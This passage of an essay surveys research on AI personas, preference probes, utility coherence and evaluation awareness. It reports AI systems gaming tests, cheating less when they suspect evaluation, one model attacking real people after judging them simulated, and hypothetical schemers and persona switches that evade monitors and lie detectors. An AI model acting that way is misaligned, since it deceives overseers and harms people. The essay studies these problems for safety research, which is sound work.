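Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* extends along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the activation reaches only 3, the rule adds 2 in the assistant's direction, and it leaves activations above 5 unchanged. The rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a malicious persona, without lowering the model's scores on four tests of ability.

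### One scale with different preferences

Character is only a rough guide to values, which are about what a system would choose over what. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices directly. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to do. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, stories and requests for help with crimes. From the choices, the researchers calculated a utility for each task, so that tasks with higher utilities tended to win their pairings. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of the task description:

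predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant and *w* is a list of weights that the researchers call the preference vector. They trained the probe without a persona prompt, so it learned the preferences of the default assistant. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's.

A probe could do this well just by recognising topics. If it had learned only that stories are popular and fraud is not, it would give a phishing email the same low score whichever character the model was playing. To test this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless version on the same topic, and supplied a finished answer to each. On average, the probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 points higher when Gemma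 was playing the assistant, but the harmful ones 1.15 points higher when it was playing Kross. A comparison probe, which used a separate program's encoding of the same text, scored the harmless tasks higher in both cases.

The researchers then measured the utilities of seven personas, including the assistant, Kross, a mathematician and a slacker. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so predicting his preferences from the assistant's would be slightly worse than chance. When a probe trained on the assistant was applied to Gemma's activations while it played Kross, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with his utilities. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did.

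The probe measures roughly how good a task seems to the active character, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences common to all the characters. The preference vector seems to work a bit like the word "delicious", which two people can use in the same sense but apply to completely different foods. Someone who understands the word can learn what each of them likes, but its meaning doesn't include a further set of preferences.

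However, the shared part is modest. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences, and each probe's predictions leaned toward the persona it was trained on.

The vector can also control Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they went from pushing strongly against the first task to pushing strongly for it, the chance that the assistant chose it rose from about 1% to about 99%. For the other six personas, the average range was about 5% to 95%. The same method could make Kross choose helpful tasks, so the vector didn't simply make Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely. In open conversation, though, adding the vector made Kross more evil, while the assistant's evil rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

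Several results suggest caution. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of its choices stayed the same, so Gemma must have other ways of choosing. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the evil persona but didn't reverse, and pushing along the vector barely affected its choices in a small trial. The researchers also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, so it was useless for predicting them. However, a similar test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed some transfer to characters trained into the weights.

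One possible explanation is that small models save space by using the same representations for several personas while larger models keep them separate, but two models are too few to tell. If it is true, a developer of a large model would need to find each persona's preferences separately, and a monitor built for the assistant persona could miss a change of persona.

### What counts as true for a character

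Representations of truth can change with a character too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to tell from Gemma 3's activations whether an answer to a yes/no question was true. They measured its success with a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, true answer) − φ(*q*, false answer)],

where φ is the classifier's score for an answer and the sum runs over all the questions *q*. A positive margin means that the classifier tends to score true answers higher. Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a couple of examples, was enough to make the margin negative. A similar classifier for ethical answers reversed as well.

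Lampinen and colleagues retrained the truth classifier to withstand this trick, then gave the model two scripted conversations, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The classifier still worked for basic science questions, but its results reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

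When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a conscious AI had much less effect than a conversation in which the model itself seemed to have made the claims. Both results fit the idea that the model represents what is true for the character it is playing better than the idea that the conversation changed its mind. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they didn't show that these representations cause the answers. The smallest Gemma model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed.

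This makes it harder to assess honesty. A lie detector trained on the assistant looks for a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it writes. If a change of character alters both, the detector may find no mismatch, even though the user has received false information.

Once a model has taken on a character, its own earlier words help keep it in character. In the experiment that turned a "ghost in the machine" back into a "language model", Beckmann and Butlin moved the attention keys and values stored for those words about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. They also asked 12 questions about experience, morality and safety, ten times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 for the ordinary assistant to 9 for a character that claims to be conscious. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1. This suggests that a developer could correct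 a persona partway through a conversation without retraining the model or deleting anything. Because the edit was artificial, the result doesn't show that identical conversations normally lead to different values.

### Does testing the assistant test the model?

The older simulator view, which the writer janus set out in 2022, is that a language model can produce a vast number of characters. The assistant is one of them, and none is the model's real self. A developer who tested the assistant would therefore learn very little about what the model will do when a conversation calls for a different character.

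Marks and colleagues keep the idea that the assistant is a character but give it a special place. On their persona selection model, a language model first learns to play many characters from its training documents. Later training works like evidence about which of them the assistant is. If the assistant gives reply *y* to request *x*, then

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character).

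A reply makes a character more probable if that character was more likely than others to give it. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, that a malicious one adds an unexplained security hole half the time, and that anyone else does so 1% of the time. After one such hole, the probability of malice is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After a second, it is about 96%. If the user had asked for the hole, a helpful programmer would also have written it, so it would not be evidence of malice. This explains why the same code does little damage when framed as teaching material.

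A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, that would have seemed to confirm the theory too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked too blatant to be ordinary carelessness, which the commenter disputed. In terms of the formula, they disagree about how likely a careless programmer is to write such code. If a careless programmer is as likely to write it as a malicious one, even 6,000 examples are no evidence of malice. The co-author's better example was a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away.

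Testing the assistant is more useful under the persona selection model than under the simulator view, because training has made the assistant the most likely character in ordinary use. But Marks and colleagues describe training as leaving a range of possible assistants, rather than a single one with the same values everywhere, and each conversation makes some of them more likely than others. A developer would therefore need to test the assistant's values and find out which conversations change them. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured fits this account, as does the finding that quite different kinds of fine-tuning lead to a similar evil character.

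Neither view settles whether anything besides the characters has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent, nicknamed a shoggoth, that plays the assistant for its own purposes, so tests of the assistant could miss the goals that matter most. At the other extreme, only the characters have goals, and the model has no more goals than an operating system does.

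A model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that mechanism could serve a goal that none of the characters has. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, most of the time. Whenever someone asks about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully says that he doesn't know. An assessor who tested each character separately would find both honest, although the system as a whole deceives its users.

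Some evidence suggests that the assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem that Claude likes, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. Claude completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave both results about equal probability. A pure simulator should favour neither result, so post-training seems to have given the weights some preferences that show up even when the assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues note that either a shoggoth with the assistant's preferences or an assistant whose traits leak into other text would explain this.

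Gilg and colleagues looked for a hidden agent in another way, by checking whether probes trained on different personas were all skewed toward the assistant's preferences. They were not, which is evidence against an assistant hidden behind every character. But the test could have missed a hidden agent whose preferences were unlike those of any of the seven personas.

### Where one persona ends

If a model has only a few distinct personas, a developer could test each of them. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three: the assistant, an evil persona, and a companion that claims to be conscious. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on extreme sports moved in very similar directions, and other researchers have found it hard to bring a model back once a conversation has made it evil. But the boundaries between personas are still unproven. If personas blend into one another, a developer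 can only test a sample of them.

The character named in a prompt is also a poor guide to which values are active. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona from a role that the assistant plays. An assistant pretending to be Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. Similarly, when asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma declined to play Damien Kross and talked about empathy and growth until the researchers pushed it along the preference vector. If an assessor tells a model to be evil and it politely refuses, the assessor may have tested only the assistant's values.

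## Evidence on whether a model's choices fit one set of preferences

Even a model that never leaves the assistant persona may choose inconsistently. Since 2025, several research groups have tested for this, mostly by giving models very large numbers of choices between two options and checking whether a single ranking could explain the answers.

### From choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

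Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the chooser picks whichever option gets the higher draw. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

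where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose the coding assistant has the same three options for its failing test as before. Over many trials, it chooses

- an honest report over more work 69% of the time;
- more work over deletion 69% of the time;
- an honest report over deletion 84% of the time.

If every variance is ½, the square root equals 1, and means of 1, 0.5 and 0 reproduce all three figures, since Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and Φ(1) = 0.84. With equal variances, the first two figures imply the third, so the third is the real test of the fit. The assistant still picks deletion over an honest report 16% of the time, but the method treats those choices as noise around a single ranking.

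Now suppose the first two figures stay the same, but the assistant chooses deletion over an honest report 69% of the time. The formula gives a probability above 50% only to the option with the higher mean, so no set of means can reproduce this cycle. If the variances are equal, the best fit gives all three options the same mean and predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 19 points on each.

### Coherence rises with capability

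Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by checking how decisively each model chose, how often three randomly selected outcomes formed a cycle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. All three measures improved as models scored higher on a standard general-knowledge exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every pair.

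Later models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four topics, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled the answers independently, so a model couldn't make its choices consistent by remembering earlier ones. The consistency must come from something the conversation instances share, most obviously their weights. This is good evidence that a model can have a ranking that no single instance has to maintain.

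Agreement between instances is much weaker evidence that they form one agent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models became more capable. If agreement between instances made them a single agent, agreement between rival companies' models should be at least some evidence that those models are one agent too. As with the twins Anna and Betty, two choosers can make choices that fit the same set of preferences without either caring whether the other succeeds.

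There is also some disagreement about what counts as incoherence. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labelled "A". Regardless of the order of the options, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50% preference for each option, and the utilities then fit the model's other choices better.

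An assessor could check this by offering $3,100. If the model had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 should make it take the money. If it still picked "A", it would be more accurate to say that the model doesn't rank the car against the money within some range of prices.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view and count cycles as incoherent even when they come from a habit of picking the first option. Across the 20 models they tested, cycles in choices between questions became rarer with capability, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that had a strong position habit. For choices between professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore be growth in decisiveness or a decline in the habit of picking the first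 option.

### What a neutral option changes

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerned the value of human lives. The researchers described different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life.

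The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small errors in the fitted utilities. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* = 1, a difference of 1.6 gives a rate of five to one, and a difference of 2.3 gives ten to one, so an error of 0.7 can double the apparent bias.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the inequality came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option and on a five-point scale with one. It favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

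One explanation is that GPT-4o has no preference and breaks ties consistently. Another is that it has a preference but learned in training to say that all lives are equal, so the preference shows only when it is forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly. Tie-breaking would not explain a real exchange rate of ten to one, because it should stop affecting the choice as soon as one option saves more lives. But Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

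They also found that models' answers to ordinary survey questions were unstable. In 180 questions from international opinion surveys, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, models compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating, or telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager, substantially changed the results for some of these pairs of values.

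Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same when they changed the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels. The two sets of results are compatible because averages over hundreds of comparisons can be stable even if answers to single survey questions are not, and because most models will rank a cure for a disease above a kayak however the question is worded.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

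Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task rather than the wording of the question. They gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, and also with no task. They fitted separate utilities to 50 outcomes in each setting.

The overall order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The ratios between the utilities of different outcomes also varied. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs shifted by far more, but the median is more reliable because a ratio becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

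Some of the changes affected choices that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other settings. An assessor who used only the bare question would have reported that the model always ranks preventing the death higher.

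The shifts look systematic. In a related test, where models compared countries on qualities such as culture and "vibes", all five models shifted toward countries in the Global South when writing a video blog and toward those in the Global North when they had no task. Trhlik and colleagues also tested how much minor changes affected one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

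It is less clear whose preferences changed. A model that writes a video blog for a user may be choosing what the user would want to say, as a speechwriter does for a politician. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure, such as a special treat, as when it suggested a practical purpose. People's choices also change with the setting, which doesn't necessarily mean that their preferences conflict. Someone might buy expensive chocolate for a birthday and cheap chocolate for baking without contradiction.

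### Choices that have consequences

In most of these experiments, the model's choice had no consequences. Wang and colleagues made the models do the tasks they chose. A model could pick a shorter or longer list of temperatures to convert, or of metaphors to write, and then had to complete it. When tasks required the same amount of output, models usually picked the shorter list more often if the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Developers probably didn't train for either tendency on purpose, so the choices seem to reflect more than an attempt to give the expected answer.

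Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the version written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

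The models could do better work, since judges preferred the version written when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well 76.8% of the time. Some outcomes also affected quality. Work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. So a strong aversion can affect how well a model writes, but its ranking of, say, one nationality's lives above another's apparently doesn't.

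This result matters for whether the rankings count as values, because values also shape the goals a system takes up, and a ranking that appears only when someone asks for it may not. However, preferences could affect behavior other than writing quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

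Preferences can also change when another player is involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one-off choices, the kind economists use to measure generosity, with choices in strategic games. In the games, the models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to environmental outcomes. The situation of a composite agent's planner and reviewer is more like the games, since the result for each depends on what the other does.

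### Three explanations of instability

A model's choices may change between tests because it has no preferences about the matter, or because it has stable preferences that the tests measure badly. Its preferences may also depend on the situation, as with the assistant that ranked honesty first when a user was present and finishing the task first when it worked overnight.

One experiment could help separate these explanations. Suppose an engineer gives the assistant the three options for the failing test in both situations, using twenty wordings in each and reversing the order of the options half the time. She fits utilities to the assistant's choices under ten of the wordings from the daytime conversations, then uses them to predict its choices under the other ten and under the overnight wordings.

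If the assistant has no preferences, her predictions will be about as good as guessing both by day and overnight. If its preferences are stable but she has been measuring them badly, utilities from one or two wordings will predict poorly, but utilities from all ten will predict well both by day and overnight. Similarly, when Davidson pooled his subjects' choices, most of their inconsistencies disappeared. If the preferences depend on the situation, the utilities might predict 90% of choices under new daytime wordings but only 55% overnight, and adding more daytime wordings wouldn't close the gap.

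The engineer should also let the assistant carry out what it chooses, because a stable habit of answering could otherwise be mistaken for a preference. She should include a neutral option, though a neutral answer can be ambiguous too. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people may struggle to choose because two things matter a great deal to them, and that forcing an answer can then distort the results. Similarly, an assistant that answers "no preference" between honesty and finishing a task might care about both rather than neither.

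Trhlik and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment. Their comparison of changes in setting with rewordings supports the third explanation for one model's opinions of countries. The evidence on how GPT-4o values lives still fits either of the first two. The broad rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found seem to hold in every setting tried so far. Different explanations may therefore be right for different choices by the same model, and an overall coherence score would not show this.

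### When the model suspects a test

A developer who uses tests to predict how an assistant will behave in deployment has to assume that it will act on the same goals in both. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

If a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test, a clean result provides much less evidence. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model identifies 900 of them as likely tests and never identifies real use that way, only the other 100 may resemble real use. A hundred clean results are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Even those 100 may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from identifying them as likely tests.

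A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. Considering the possibility of a test is also weaker than believing in it. And if the model had the same suspicion just as often during ordinary work, tests and work would be alike in this respect. To find out whether suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to compare how the model behaves with and without it.

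For its report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had another model judge the results. The judge connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

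A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did make such a comparison. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment built to tempt models into cheating. The extra line might also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Trying a line that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help to show whether the drop came from that hint or from the model's belief that it was being tested.

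Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is not real. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its answers about harm poorly predicted its actions.

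## Evidence on whether failures over long tasks serve one goal

Most preference tests use one short question at a time. A coding assistant may work on the same bug for hours, and its failures are harder to interpret. If it deletes the failing test in every run, the deletion probably serves some goal. The failures look more like accidents if they vary, for example if it deletes the test in one run, breaks the login page in the next and fixes the wrong bug in a third. Researchers have tried to measure this difference.

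### The hot mess theory

Many fears about advanced AI involve a machine that pursues the wrong goal so consistently that it takes over the world to achieve it. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligence brings such consistency, since people are the most intelligent animals and constantly sabotage their own plans. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

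To test the idea, he had colleagues list 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain what each one does. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the raters disagreed wildly about coherence.

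Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suspected that the raters had confused coherence with simplicity. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing. A person who wants food can grow, buy or steal it, and so looks less coherent to an observer who expects the same few actions each time. The commenters also denied that an incoherent AI would be safe, since people are far less consistent than amoebas but still kill vast numbers of them by pouring bleach down drains.

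### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced most of the opinions with measurements. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the intended one. Variance is how widely the individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance,

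error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where the sums run over all the tasks. It is 0 if a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

On coding tasks, each run either passes or fails each of *T* unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the program. If *p*ⱼ is the share of runs that pass test *j*, then

bias² = (1/*T*) Σ (1 − *p*ⱼ)² and variance = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

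Suppose two coders each fail one of four tests per run. The first always fails the fourth test, so its error of 0.25 is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails a test chosen at random each run, so every test has a pass rate of 0.75. Its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Its total error is also 0.25, but its error-incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75.

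For tests like these, if an engineer picks one of the failures at random and runs the task again, error-incoherence is the probability that the same test will pass.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In most of their experiments, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, and safety questions, including some about whether a model would accept being disconnected. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

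When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. It also rose with the number of actions a model took on SWE-bench. In one extreme case, when asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample.

Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

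Model size had no such regular effect. On the easier MMLU questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models were more accurate on both kinds of question, but on the hardest ones their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

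Averaging several answers made errors more consistent, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging *E* independent answers reduces variance to 1/*E* of its original size and leaves bias unchanged. If a model's squared bias is 0.0625 and its variance is 0.1875, averaging four answers lowers the variance to about 0.047, which lowers error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. The researchers confirmed the 1/*E* pattern with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They point out that averaging is seldom practical for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

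In another experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl,

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is the lowest point and the matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape. Each model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to *b*, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn what to aim for before they learn to pursue it reliably.

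But variance in this experiment reflects only differences between starting points, because the models always chose the most likely next symbol and so always finished in the same place from the same start. Suppose the starting points lie evenly around *b* and a model always stops one unit short of it. The model fails the same way every time, but its shortfalls point in all directions and cancel in the average, so the whole error counts as variance.

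In their summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake, a possibility their tasks were not designed to test.

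### Rare failures and hidden goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance does not show how large the error is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million makes very few errors, even though nearly all of its error is variance. A very capable system with those figures could still do enormous harm. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent on this measure.

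Sohl-Dickstein replied that the first model would still be much less worrying than one with a large bias, because any unintended goals it pursued would differ between instances. That seems right as far as instances are concerned, since copies that fail in different ways are less likely to work together against their users than copies that all fail in the same way.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence that error-incoherence rises with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein considers the survey and the bowl experiment good evidence, but accepts that the results from language models are mixed. The critic considers the survey worthless as evidence, and argues that the smallest models in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it. If so, their large bias doesn't show that they had a different goal, and a fall in bias as models get larger is little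 evidence of how goals change.

Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the question could still affect how much the answers vary. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers even if reasoning for longer did not make a model less consistent.

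A better test is to set the length of reasoning instead of observing it. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may help models go back and correct mistakes. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model has already made a mistake.

The critic's most serious complaint is that the paper leaves out schemers, AIs that behave well until they can safely pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody intended. But it would show up only if it acted on its goal during the tests. A schemer that behaved perfectly during them would make no errors for researchers to classify.

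Error-incoherence would also be misleading for a schemer that acts rarely. Suppose a coder sabotages one run in a hundred of the same task, always making the same test fail. The squared bias for that test is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so error-incoherence is 0.99. A coder that makes an innocent typo in one run out of a hundred gets the same score. Error-incoherence for a single pass-or-fail test always equals the pass rate, so rare failures score as incoherent whatever causes them. If the sabotage happens only when a certain customer's name appears in the code, an assessor could discover this by analysing those runs separately. Within that group, the error would be pure bias.

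### One goal and several shortcuts

A system can also score as incoherent while pursuing the same unintended goal in every run. Suppose the coder's goal is always a clean test run, whether or not the program works. In each run it picks one of four shortcuts at random, such as deleting a test. The assessor has four hidden tests, and each shortcut makes a different one fail. The coder's error-incoherence is 0.75, the same as for a coder that breaks something at random.

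If the assessor had scored the runs by whether the coder's own tests passed, every run would have had the same result. The score is high because it depends on distance from the intended outcome, and the coder can miss that outcome in many ways while achieving another. Varying one's actions can even be part of pursuing a goal well, as when a poker player bluffs at random.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether it takes the same path. The coding agent that takes shortcuts reaches the same unintended result by different paths, but an assessor will notice this only by guessing what that result is.

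Blocking one of the shortcuts, as with the read-only test file, would help to test the guess. If the coder is trying to get a clean run, the other three hidden tests should each fail in about 33% of runs instead of 25%. If the coder instead makes four kinds of careless mistake equally often and the assessor prevents one kind, the other three should stay at about 25% each, and the remaining quarter of the runs should have no failures.

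*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that models that flattered users followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while models that gamed their scoring did so in very different ways. Some repeated the same question to raise a count, and others tried to guess the test cases. The responses of a smaller and a larger model differed about ten times as much for gaming as for flattery. Training the models to answer consistently reduced gaming and increased flattery. These results suggest that gaming is a collection of narrow habits rather than a single robust aim, but only an experiment like blocking a shortcut could show whether the different tricks serve the same end.

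### Between runs and within one run

Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs of the same task, so it is closer to a measure of unity across copies than of unity over time. Suppose a coder in effect chooses at random, at the start of each job, whether to work honestly or cheat throughout. Its results vary a great deal between runs, although it keeps to one goal within each of them. Another coder might abandon the bug it is meant to fix halfway through every job and spend the rest of its time renaming variables. If this always makes the same tests fail, its error-incoherence is 0, even though it never keeps its goal to the end of a run.

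In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher also acknowledged that the group hadn't studied whether the errors within a single run are related. The measurements still matter to developers because they show that it is hard to predict from one failed long run how the next one will fail.

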